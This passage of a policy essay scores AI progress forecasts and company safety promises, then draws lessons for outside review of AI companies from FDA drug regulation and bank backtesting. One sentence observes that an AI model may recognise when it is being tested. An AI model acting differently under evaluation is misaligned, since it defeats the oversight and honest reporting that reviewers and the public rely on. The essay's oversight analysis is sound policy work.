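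Individual forecasters in either group also failed to beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual's forecast. An outsider should therefore prefer a panel's median to a famous person's forecast, and check whether either one is more accurate than extending the trend.

AI Digest's survey for 2025 had 421 respondents, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress.

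| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
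| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were generally good, though respondents who answered later had an advantage. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, partway through. The largest error was on revenue. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, made the same error, and wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new edition of the survey, whose questions settle at the end of December.

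Larger panels have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of 339 experts, which also polls superforecasters and the public. In April 2026, LEAP asked its respondents how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

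*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at only 7%, but thinks most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment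 so far.

According to Todd, company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and only by a little. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, which describes extremely fast progress, has also predicted faster progress than has occurred, though Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the figure at 70% to 90%, but by then the group had dropped older predictions from the calculation, including its benchmark predictions for mid-2025. One of those had been well behind schedule, since it predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified and the actual score was 74.5%. The two figures therefore don't measure the same thing, though the group disclosed the change, so readers can allow for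 it.

### Company leaders and sceptics by one rule

Public figures rarely give probabilities, so scoring their predictions requires a convention. The one used here is to take the words as spoken and count the deadline from the day of the statement. Unless the speaker gave a number, a plain "will" counts as 90% and "probably" or "likely" as 70%.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Probability | Came true? | Brier score |
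|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within six months | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No AI system able to do more than four tasks on a set list by the end of 2025 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2021 | AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 16% | Yes | 0.71 |
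| Paul Christiano, 2021 | The same | 8% | Yes | 0.85 |

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI companies' claims, has by far the best score. But betting against dramatic change by a close date usually wins, as the no-change rule did in the tournament, and it fails when change comes quickly. In 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would probably emerge within a year. Marcus called this forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Schmidt may have missed the deadline by a few months, and on a strict reading would score 0.49, but anyone who planned around Marcus's view would have been much further off.

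The Brier score ignores how late a prediction comes true, so it helps to record the delay as well. Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. An outsider might reasonably extend the leaders' dates by the same ratio when planning, though it would be risky to assume the ratio will hold for predictions about the whole economy.

Yudkowsky and Christiano gave their probabilities in a debate about how suddenly AI would progress. AI Forecast Ledger lists Yudkowsky's prediction as its only hit. He scored better than Christiano, but he had given the event only "at least 16%", and both would have scored better by guessing 50%. Readers can't see this on a scoreboard that shows only hits and misses.

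Five forecasts from five people are far too few to rank anyone, but more will settle soon. In 2025, Musk said that AI smarter than any human at anything might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". If we read that as 99% confidence, the forecast will score 0.98 if no such AI exists by 31 December 2026. A miss looks likely, because no model met the employee standard on any task in Epoch AI's November test. Marcus predicted that humanoid home robots would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's forecast that AI will be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by the end of 2027.

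### Does accuracy about capabilities carry over to catastrophe?

A good record of predicting AI progress is some reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of catastrophic risk, because that estimate usually includes a forecast of capabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe by 2040, and a 10% chance that it then does. The overall risk is 1%. If the forecaster's record shows that the first number should have been 50%, the overall risk rises to 5%, even if the second number stays the same.

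Something like this may be happening on the LEAP panel. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-level scale, with the rise of humans at level 10. The experts' average moved about half as far. Neither change is directly about catastrophe, because a technology can have an enormous impact without killing anyone.

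The evidence for a link between accuracy and views on catastrophe is weak. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert in the tournament put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. The institute later compared people's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. Similarly, Epoch AI found in the 2025 survey that people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later.

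Accuracy measured on so few questions is very noisy, which pushes any correlation towards zero, so a real link could have gone unnoticed. But there is also reason to expect no link, because the tournament's most and least worried forecasters about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both sides predict the same things for the next few years, scoring those predictions can't show which side is right about the rest of the century.

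The two kinds of forecast also depend on different causes. Whether a powerful model leads to disaster depends on what companies, voters and governments do about it, and people who are good at extending trend lines may have no special insight into that. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author. In a 2021 essay about the years to 2026, Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that reason in notes to themselves and then become agents. He also predicted a surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, which mostly didn't happen. In *AI 2027*, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026, but in reality they still compete. These are one forecaster's misses, but respondents to the 2025 survey also predicted public opinion less accurately than benchmarks.

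Catastrophe forecasts have no settled outcomes to score, and waiting helps very little. In the earlier adversarial collaboration, the worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%. If both groups spread the risk evenly over the years, the worried group would give a decade without catastrophe a probability of about 97%, and the sceptics almost 100%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.03, which should barely change anyone's view. A decade without catastrophe would be stronger evidence against the forecasts of people who expect most of the danger to come soon.

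The Brier score is also nearly useless for very small probabilities. If the event doesn't happen, the scores of a forecaster who said 1 in 1,000 and one who said 1 in a million differ by only about 0.000001. People's estimates can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Readers of the tournament report noticed that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. One of the institute's staff thought the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's own participants, who were more used to such questions.

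Even very large samples may not help with the questions that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

A good record of predicting capabilities is therefore a reason to trust someone's forecasts of what models will soon be able to do, which are one kind of premise in a risk report. It is a much weaker reason to trust their probability of disaster. Outsiders could learn more by scoring forecasts of smaller harms, such as how many times in a year AI agents will break into a third party's systems. These incidents happen often enough to count, and they depend on both the models' behaviour and the companies' precautions, as a catastrophe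 probably would.

### Danger thresholds as forecasts

Companies also, in effect, predict their own behavior when they publish a safety framework that promises a specific response if a model reaches a given level of danger. Outsiders can estimate the probability that a company will keep its promise and score that estimate like any other forecast.

OpenAI's record in AI Digest's survey is mixed. The company raised three of its four ratings in 2025, so some respondents had been too cynical in expecting it to avoid the scrutiny that higher ratings attract. But a higher rating is still OpenAI's own judgement, so the survey tested whether people could predict what OpenAI would say about the danger, and only indirectly whether they could predict the danger itself. The persuasion threshold failed without anyone crossing it, because OpenAI removed the category.

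Anthropic promised in its framework to strengthen protection once its models came close to giving real help with biological weapons. It introduced that protection in May 2025, so it kept the promise, apart from the eleven-month gap for contractors' chats. In August 2026 it rewrote two other thresholds, including the one for automated research that METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed.

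The most important promise was Anthropic's policy commitment, from 2023, to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. There is a serious argument for this, because a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful competitor. An outsider could have anticipated that argument in 2023 and judged that a promise so hard to keep might not last.

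A company that rewrites a promise before having to act on it hasn't strictly broken it, so asking whether Anthropic broke its promise misses the rewrite. A better question in 2023 would have been, "On 1 March 2026, will Anthropic's published policy still commit it to pause even if its competitors don't?" Someone who trusted the policy and said 90% would have scored 0.81, the same as Amodei scored for his prediction about code.

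To forecast promises this way, an outsider should save the policy's exact text on the day of the forecast and score the forecast against that version. If the company loosens or deletes the commitment before the deadline, that counts as a failure, but tightening it doesn't. The outsider can record any good reasons the company had for a change, but they don't affect the score. The outcome also helps predict whether the company will keep its next promise, though one or two cases are weak evidence.

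The White House accord, whose first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026, is an easy place to start. A journalist could write down now how likely each of the six companies is to have hired its auditor by then, and settle all six forecasts in January, provided the rule for settling them defines "auditor" in advance.

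## What drug regulation shows

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, decides which drugs companies may sell without having invented any of them. This seems encouraging for outsiders judging AI companies, though the FDA, unlike a journalist, employs physicians, statisticians and chemists and can demand data and refuse approval. Its reviewers still lack the maker's knowledge, such as how many trials the company ran, which results it set aside and what happened to each patient.

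No body that oversees frontier AI has both the expertise and the power. The UK's AI Security Institute has specialists but depends on companies for access to unreleased models, and no law in California, New York or the EU requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

The FDA's process answers the gap in knowledge at several points:

1. Before giving a new drug to people, the company files its plan and its laboratory evidence, then waits 30 days while the FDA decides whether to stop it.
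2. The company registers with the FDA every trial it intends to rely on, including how it will analyse the results.
3. When it applies for approval, it hands over the results and the raw data.
4. FDA statisticians redo the analysis.
5. Inspectors visit some of the hospitals and clinics that ran the trials.
6. In difficult cases, a committee of outside experts questions both sides in public and votes.
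7. After approval, the company has to report suspected harms, and the FDA can add warnings or seek the drug's withdrawal.

### What the FDA saw and what doctors read

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) examined 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total. For each trial, it compared the verdict in the FDA's files with what appeared in medical journals.

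| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found that 94% of the published trials were positive, while the FDA's figure for all the trials was 51%. The published articles also overstated the drugs' average advantage over placebo by 32%, and they overstated it for each of the 12 drugs. The drugs still beat placebo on average, so doctors were misled more about how well the drugs worked than about whether they worked. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held papers back or journals had turned them down.

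*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, a 2022 follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, reports that the FDA had seven trials of the antidepressant vilazodone, two positive and five negative. Only the two positive trials appeared in journals. If a drug does nothing, a trial has about a 2.5% chance of seeming to show a benefit. Two successes in two trials would then happen by luck about once in 1,600 times, but at least two in seven would happen about once in 80. The FDA approved vilazodone anyway, and 1 in 80 is still fair evidence that it does something. But a doctor who knew of only the two published trials would have thought the evidence about twenty times stronger than it was.

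An AI company that runs seven evaluations and describes only two leaves its readers in the same position. The remedy would be for someone outside the company to keep a list of every evaluation it starts, but nobody does. Companies write the summaries that California requires, and readers have no such list to check them against.

The FDA's files haven't always been easy for outsiders to see either. For the older antidepressants, Turner and colleagues relied on paper copies that other researchers had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, by a different team, also used such a request, but the material the team received lacked key results for nine trials, all of them unsuccessful.

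### Does registering trials in advance help?

In 2000 the US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers declare a trial's main outcome before they know the results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

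Researchers had registered none of the earlier trials before publication and all of the later ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Newer drugs may have been worse, or ordinary care may have become harder to improve on. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a switch from placebos to tougher comparisons, since about 60% of trials in each period used a placebo.

Their best evidence for registration comes from the later group, where 12 of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half the trials might have reported a success, which is not far from the earlier rate.

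Reporting of antidepressant trials also improved after registration became compulsory. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues found that journals accurately reported 47% of the negative trials of drugs approved from 2008 to 2013, up from 11% for the older drugs. They think the new rules probably played a major part, but that lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough to bring about the improvement without the rules. They also report that the US government had left uncollected more than $5 billion in fines for missing trial results.

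The AI equivalent would be an evaluation plan filed before testing starts. It would state which tests the company will run, how many attempts the model will get, what tools it will have and which result would change the company's decision. Outside researchers sometimes file such plans, as Active Site did for its trial of novices in a biology lab. Companies do part of this when they publish danger thresholds in their safety frameworks, but no law requires them to register individual tests. A registered plan for Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 could have exposed the survey's flaws in advance by showing the answer options and whose answers the company would follow up.

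There are two reasonable objections to publishing a test plan in advance. The plan could give away the test questions, which might then end up in training data. A new model may also do something nobody anticipated, so testers need freedom to improvise. The company could deal with the first problem by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of its plan and revealing the plan later. For the second, it could follow drug researchers, who report unplanned analyses but label them as unplanned. Reporting standards for AI tests serve part of the same purpose, but they apply after the company has seen the results.

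### Tamiflu and the full study reports

Outsiders can learn from a public register that a trial exists, but often little about how it went. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes how Germany's health technology institute checked whether documents contained the information needed to judge a trial. Companies' full study reports for regulators had complete information on 90% of the required items, compared with 51% for entries in public registers and 46% for journal articles.

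Governments stockpiled Tamiflu, a flu drug made by Roche, in case of a pandemic. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, only two of the ten company trials in a key analysis of the drug had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Reviewers from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, spent four and a half years trying to get the full reports. The BMJ (2014), which campaigned with them, reported that the material came to more than 160,000 pages, including reports on Relenza, a similar drug.

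*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) used these reports to analyse 46 trials. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions and caused nausea and vomiting in some patients. By then, England's health department had spent more than £500 million on stockpiling the two drugs.

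Three of the reviewers, Heneghan, Jefferson and Doshi, wrote that the World Health Organization and the US and European disease-control agencies had never reviewed the full reports. An outsider who counted those agencies as three expert endorsements of the drug would have been relying on people who had not read most of the evidence.

The full reports didn't end the argument. Roche rejected the review's methods and conclusions in Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*, and the US agency went on recommending the drug. The review's result on hospital admissions was compatible with anything from about nine fewer admissions per 1,000 people treated to eight more. A later, larger analysis, *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, again found no significant reduction. But *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir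 Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* points to observational studies in which severely ill patients who took Tamiflu were less likely to die. Those studies weren't randomised, so the patients who took the drug may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. The trials were mostly of people who weren't severely ill, so both findings could be right.

### Study 329

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested the antidepressant paroxetine against an older drug and a placebo in 275 adolescents with depression. A 2001 journal article on the trial, known as Study 329, reported that paroxetine was effective and safe. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for misreporting its paroxetine trials in children, and as part of the settlement GSK put summaries of its trial results online. Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective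 and unsafe for teens* (2015) reports that GSK paid a record $3 billion in 2012 to settle US charges, partly over its promotion of paroxetine.

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial according to its original plan. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo. The 1.6-point difference was not statistically significant, and it was below the 4 points that the plan had set as the smallest difference that would matter to patients.

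The company's internal report contained the same figures. The journal article had emphasized four other measures, which were not in the plan and were the only ones to show a significant benefit. Anyone with the plan and the internal report could have spotted the problem without seeing any patient records.

The harms were harder to find because the company had recorded most suicidal behaviour under the label "emotional lability". Le Noury and colleagues recoded the events and included those that happened while patients were coming off the drug. The table shows how many patients had suicidal or self-injuring behaviour according to each source.

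| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 5 | 1 |
| Company's internal report | 7 | 1 |
| Reanalysis | 11 | 2 |

By a standard calculation, chance could easily produce a gap of 5 to 1, but probably not one of 11 to 2. The team also read the original case forms for 93 of the 275 patients. For those on paroxetine, the company's listing had left out 23 of 159 adverse events.

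Two of the researchers behind the reanalysis had a reason to find harm. Le Noury and colleagues disclose that one had been an expert witness against GSK over paroxetine and that a law firm had paid the other to analyse documents for a class action. They also concede that different coding choices would give different counts of adverse events. GSK denied that the original article was false or misleading. Le Noury and colleagues published their data and a case-by-case account of the coding, so a sceptic can count the events again instead of having to decide whom to trust.

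The FDA never approved paroxetine for adolescents, but doctors could still prescribe it to them, and many relied on the journal article. So a regulator with the full data can reach a sound judgement without correcting what others believe.

Outsiders can also misread good data. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski used GSK's online trial results to argue that the company's diabetes drug Avandia raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a re-examination of a large trial didn't confirm the danger. The warning was still useful because it prompted the work that settled the question.

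For a frontier model, the transcripts of test runs are the equivalent of the case forms. Outsiders have analysed some, including those from the Mythos 5 test, but they need a company's consent to see transcripts of the tests it has run itself. Reviewing transcripts is in one respect easier than reviewing drug trial records, because software records a test run in full and AI models can help search the logs. A reviewer with the right to demand transcripts could probably do in weeks what took the Cochrane team years.

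### Checking that the data are real

Reanalyzing a trial's data doesn't help if someone made the data up. FDA inspectors therefore compare a company's submission with the records at trial sites, but in 2007 the US health department's inspector general estimated that the FDA had inspected only about 1% of sites over six years.

Inspectors' findings may not reach readers either. Charles Seife (2015) identified 57 published trials in which FDA inspectors had found serious problems, including falsified data. Only 3 of the 78 resulting articles mentioned these problems.

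The nearest AI equivalent to an FDA inspector is METR's team inside Anthropic, which has better day-to-day access than an inspector but no legal right to be there. A drug company puts its approval at risk if it sends an inspector away.

### Advisory committees and Aduhelm

An FDA advisory committee hears the company's case and the agency's analysis, usually in public, and votes on questions the FDA has written. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote. Daval and colleagues (2023) examined drug meetings held from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's action matched 88% of the votes. It approved 97% of the new drugs that committees favoured and a third of those they opposed. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross studied recommendations from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency disagreed with 22% of them, and in most of those cases was stricter than the committee. The two studies may differ partly because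 the FDA often sends an application back and approves it later, so the result depends on how long after the vote researchers check the FDA's decision.

High agreement between committee votes and FDA decisions doesn't show that the votes influence the FDA, since the committee and the agency may be responding to the same evidence. A committee is most useful to an outsider when it disagrees with the agency, because the agency then has to explain its decision.

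In 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after an interim analysis predicted they would fail. With more data, one trial seemed to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22%, while the other showed no benefit. The FDA worked closely with Biogen to interpret the results, and the two jointly wrote the main briefing document for the agency's advisory committee. In November 2020 the committee considered whether the successful trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA's own statistical reviewer was also unconvinced.

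The FDA approved Aduhelm in June 2021 on a different basis. The drug removed amyloid plaques from the brain, and the agency considered this reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three committee members resigned. The European regulator's committee recommended against approval, and US congressional investigators criticised the FDA's collaboration with Biogen. In 2024 Biogen announced it was abandoning the drug.

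The FDA had expertise, full data and the power to refuse, but it still approved Aduhelm, a decision that most of the outside experts thought unjustified. Close cooperation may have been part of the reason, because reviewers who spend months working on a problem with a company can come to see it the company's way. METR's staff at Anthropic face the same risk. Outsiders could still see what had gone wrong with Aduhelm because the FDA published the votes and the statistician's dissent.

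Frontier AI has no equivalent of the FDA's public advisory committee meetings. At such a meeting, a company would defend its risk report, a reviewer with full access would present objections, and independent experts would vote on specific premises, such as whether the company's models lack strong covert capabilities. Secret evidence would need a closed session, as trade secrets sometimes do at the FDA. Finding experts with no ties to the companies would be harder. The reviewer should probably write the questions put to a vote, since the Aduhelm committee never voted on the argument that led to the drug's approval.

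### Deadlines and fees

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of FDA reviews, and in return the agency has promised to decide most applications by a target date. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. Faster reviews help patients who are waiting for a good drug, but they might also let more bad ones through.

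Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They initially reported serious safety problems (a withdrawal or the most severe type of warning) in 14% of the first group and 3% of the second. The FDA then found mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings and said that the agency's records had errors too. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

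The correction lowered the ratio to three, from nearly five, but did not overturn the main finding. That finding depends on only about 13 drugs with safety problems in one group and 11 in the other, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 percentage points. It also doesn't prove that haste caused the problems, because the drugs that take reviewers right up to a deadline may be the most doubtful ones. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, told CTV News in *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* that the agency would not approve a drug if it wasn't ready. A later study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again linked approvals just before deadlines to more safety problems.

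The fees drug companies pay the FDA worry people less than those AI companies pay to auditors of their choice, because a drug company can't take its US application to another regulator. The pressure is on timing instead. An AI reviewer may have weeks or less between a finished model and its release, and the company usually doesn't have to wait for the review. Readers should therefore check how long the reviewer had with the final model, and be somewhat suspicious of a favourable verdict that arrived just before launch.

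### Watching for harm after approval

Trials are too small to catch rare harms. By the rule of three, a reaction that none of 3,000 patients had could still affect 1 user in 1,000. The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports once a drug is on sale. Companies must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days, whether or not they believe the drug was responsible.

California's 15-day rule for reporting AI incidents is much narrower than the drug rule. A drug company has to report ambiguous cases so that the FDA can look for a pattern, while an AI company can decide that a worrying episode doesn't meet the definition of an incident. A better AI rule would also cover near misses.

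Individual reports don't show how common a harm is, because many cases go unreported and nobody knows exactly how many people took the drug. The FDA has a second system, Sentinel, which supplies that number by searching health-insurance and medical records. For AI, the corresponding records are the companies' usage logs. Anthropic did a similar search of 481 million transcripts, but it was examining its own logs, and only after something had gone wrong.

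Even this kind of surveillance can be slow. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

### Where the comparison fails

A drug stays the same after approval. Doctors in 2015 were prescribing the same paroxetine molecule that SmithKline Beecham had tested in the 1990s, so a reanalysis was still useful nearly two decades after the trial. A four-and-a-half-year fight over a frontier model's test records would end long after the company had replaced the model. Brundage and colleagues propose periodically reviewing things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, and adding a fresh review for each new release or serious incident. The FDA's schedule also starts before anyone takes the drug. An AI version that began at public release would miss the months when a company's own staff use the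 model.

Drug trials can also measure the harm itself. Study 329 could count patients who injured themselves. AI evaluations mostly measure things that should predict harm, such as whether a model attacks a simulated network. Doctors have learned to distrust such substitutes. In Kaplan and Irvin's sample, one trial published in 1991 tested drugs that doctors expected to prevent sudden deaths by suppressing irregular heartbeats. The drugs did suppress them, but patients who took the drugs died more often than those who didn't. Aduhelm's approval also depended on a substitute, the removal of plaques. A drug regulator can at least demand a follow-up trial that measures deaths, but nobody can run such a trial for AI catastrophes.

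AI models also differ from drugs because a model may recognise that it is being tested. In drug trials, researchers hide from patients and doctors who is getting the real drug, which prevents most of the ways people's expectations distort results. Testers have no equally reliable way to hide a test from a model.

Most of these differences are better read as reasons to give AI reviewers more access than drug reviewers get, although people sometimes cite them as reasons an FDA for AI couldn't work. If models keep changing, a reviewer needs continuous access. If evaluations only predict harm indirectly, the reviewer needs transcripts and training records to judge how good the prediction is. If nobody can observe a sample of catastrophes, near misses are the best available evidence, and companies hold most of the records of them. An FDA reviewer doesn't need to know everything about how a drug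 works, because a good trial shows what it does to people, but an AI reviewer has no equivalent trial.

The FDA can check its methods against decades of approved drugs, and researchers such as Carpenter could count how many went wrong. But even a reviewer with every log Anthropic has would have no past catastrophes to compare with the models' behaviour, and would have to estimate the chance of one by judgement. Deeper access can also be riskier than it is with drugs, because leaked weights would do far more damage than a leaked trial report. The case for access is therefore strongest for transcripts, lists of evaluations and incident logs. These would fill the kind of gaps that misled doctors about antidepressants and Tamiflu, and sharing them doesn't require anyone to copy the model.

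## What bank supervision shows

Bank supervisors face a problem that drug reviewers mostly don't. A bank changes its positions every day, so any verdict on it dates quickly, and supervisors have to rely partly on risk models that the bank built itself. They have several ways of checking those models:

- Resident examiners work inside the largest banks all year, reading internal records and questioning staff.
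- Examiners give each US bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5. The rating's name, CAMELS, comes from its six parts: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.
- In a stress test, the supervisor invents a severe recession and estimates how much each large bank would lose in it. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) uses its own models for this.
- Validators, who work for the bank but did not build the model, look for flaws in it. Examiners then check the validators' work.
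- In backtesting, the bank compares the model's past forecasts with what actually happened.

Some of these five practices have rough counterparts in AI. The UK's AI Security Institute runs its own tests, and Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team does a job like the validators'. AI companies have nothing like routine backtesting, the only one of the five that checks a risk model's predictions against what happened.

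### The traffic-light test

A bank that uses its own trading model must state each day a loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. If it states $10 million and then loses $12 million, that day counts as an exceedance. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) classifies banks as green if they have up to 4 exceedances in 250 trading days (about a year), yellow if they have 5 to 9, and red if they have 10 or more. The committee sets international standards, which national regulators write into their own rules.

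A sound model should produce 2.5 exceedances a year on average, but luck will push some years higher. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceedances is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. For 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 exceedances, this gives 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. A sound model therefore leaves the green zone in 10.8% of years. Over five separate years, it has about a 44% chance of leaving at least once.

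The table gives the chance of each colour for a sound model and for three that understate the risk.

| Days on which losses really exceed the stated figure | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (sound model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A red result is strong evidence that a bank's model is bad, but a green one is weak evidence that it is sound. A green year is only about twice as likely with a sound model as with one whose losses exceed the stated figure twice as often as they should. Three separate green years are about eight times as likely with the sound model, so the evidence builds up if the bank keeps the same model. AI companies replace their models too quickly for evidence to build up this way.

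No single pass mark would reliably separate good models from bad ones, so the committee has a yellow zone. In that zone the burden of proof is on the bank, which needs more capital (money from shareholders that can absorb losses) unless it can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in force since 2023, keeps the same boundaries but calls the middle zone amber. It also requires testing of individual trading desks, and a desk with more than 12 exceedances in a year loses the use of its model. If a bank can't produce the figures for a day, that day counts as an exceedance. By contrast, Anthropic in effect counted a missing answer as a reassuring one in its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6.

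Banks have found ways to make the test easier. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks compared their models with profits that included fees and commissions. Fees bring in money even on bad days, so they can hide a trading loss that should have counted. The current Basel text excludes fees and commissions from the comparison. National rules differ and change, so anyone relying on these details should check them. US regulators, for example, proposed new capital rules on 19 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary on a Columbia Law School blog.

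### Why the test fails for rare disasters

Backtesting works for trading because a bank gets a new result every day. If an AI company claimed that the chance of catastrophe was 1% a year, collecting 250 results would take 250 years. Pooling results from five companies would cut that to 50 years, but they train similar models by similar methods, so the results wouldn't be independent. Each exceedance would also be a catastrophe, so backtesting could reveal an understated risk only after the harm had occurred.

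Bank supervisors also have to judge estimates of very rare losses. The Basel formula for loans aims to cover losses in all but one year in 1,000, and no bank has 1,000 years of records. Supervisors can compare the number of defaults a bank predicted for a year with the number that occurred, but they have to trust the formula for extreme losses.

Even a good run of daily results can mislead if conditions change. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) draws on 497 quarterly records from large American, European and Canadian banks. A sound model should average 0.63 exceedances a quarter.

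| Period | Average exceedances per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |

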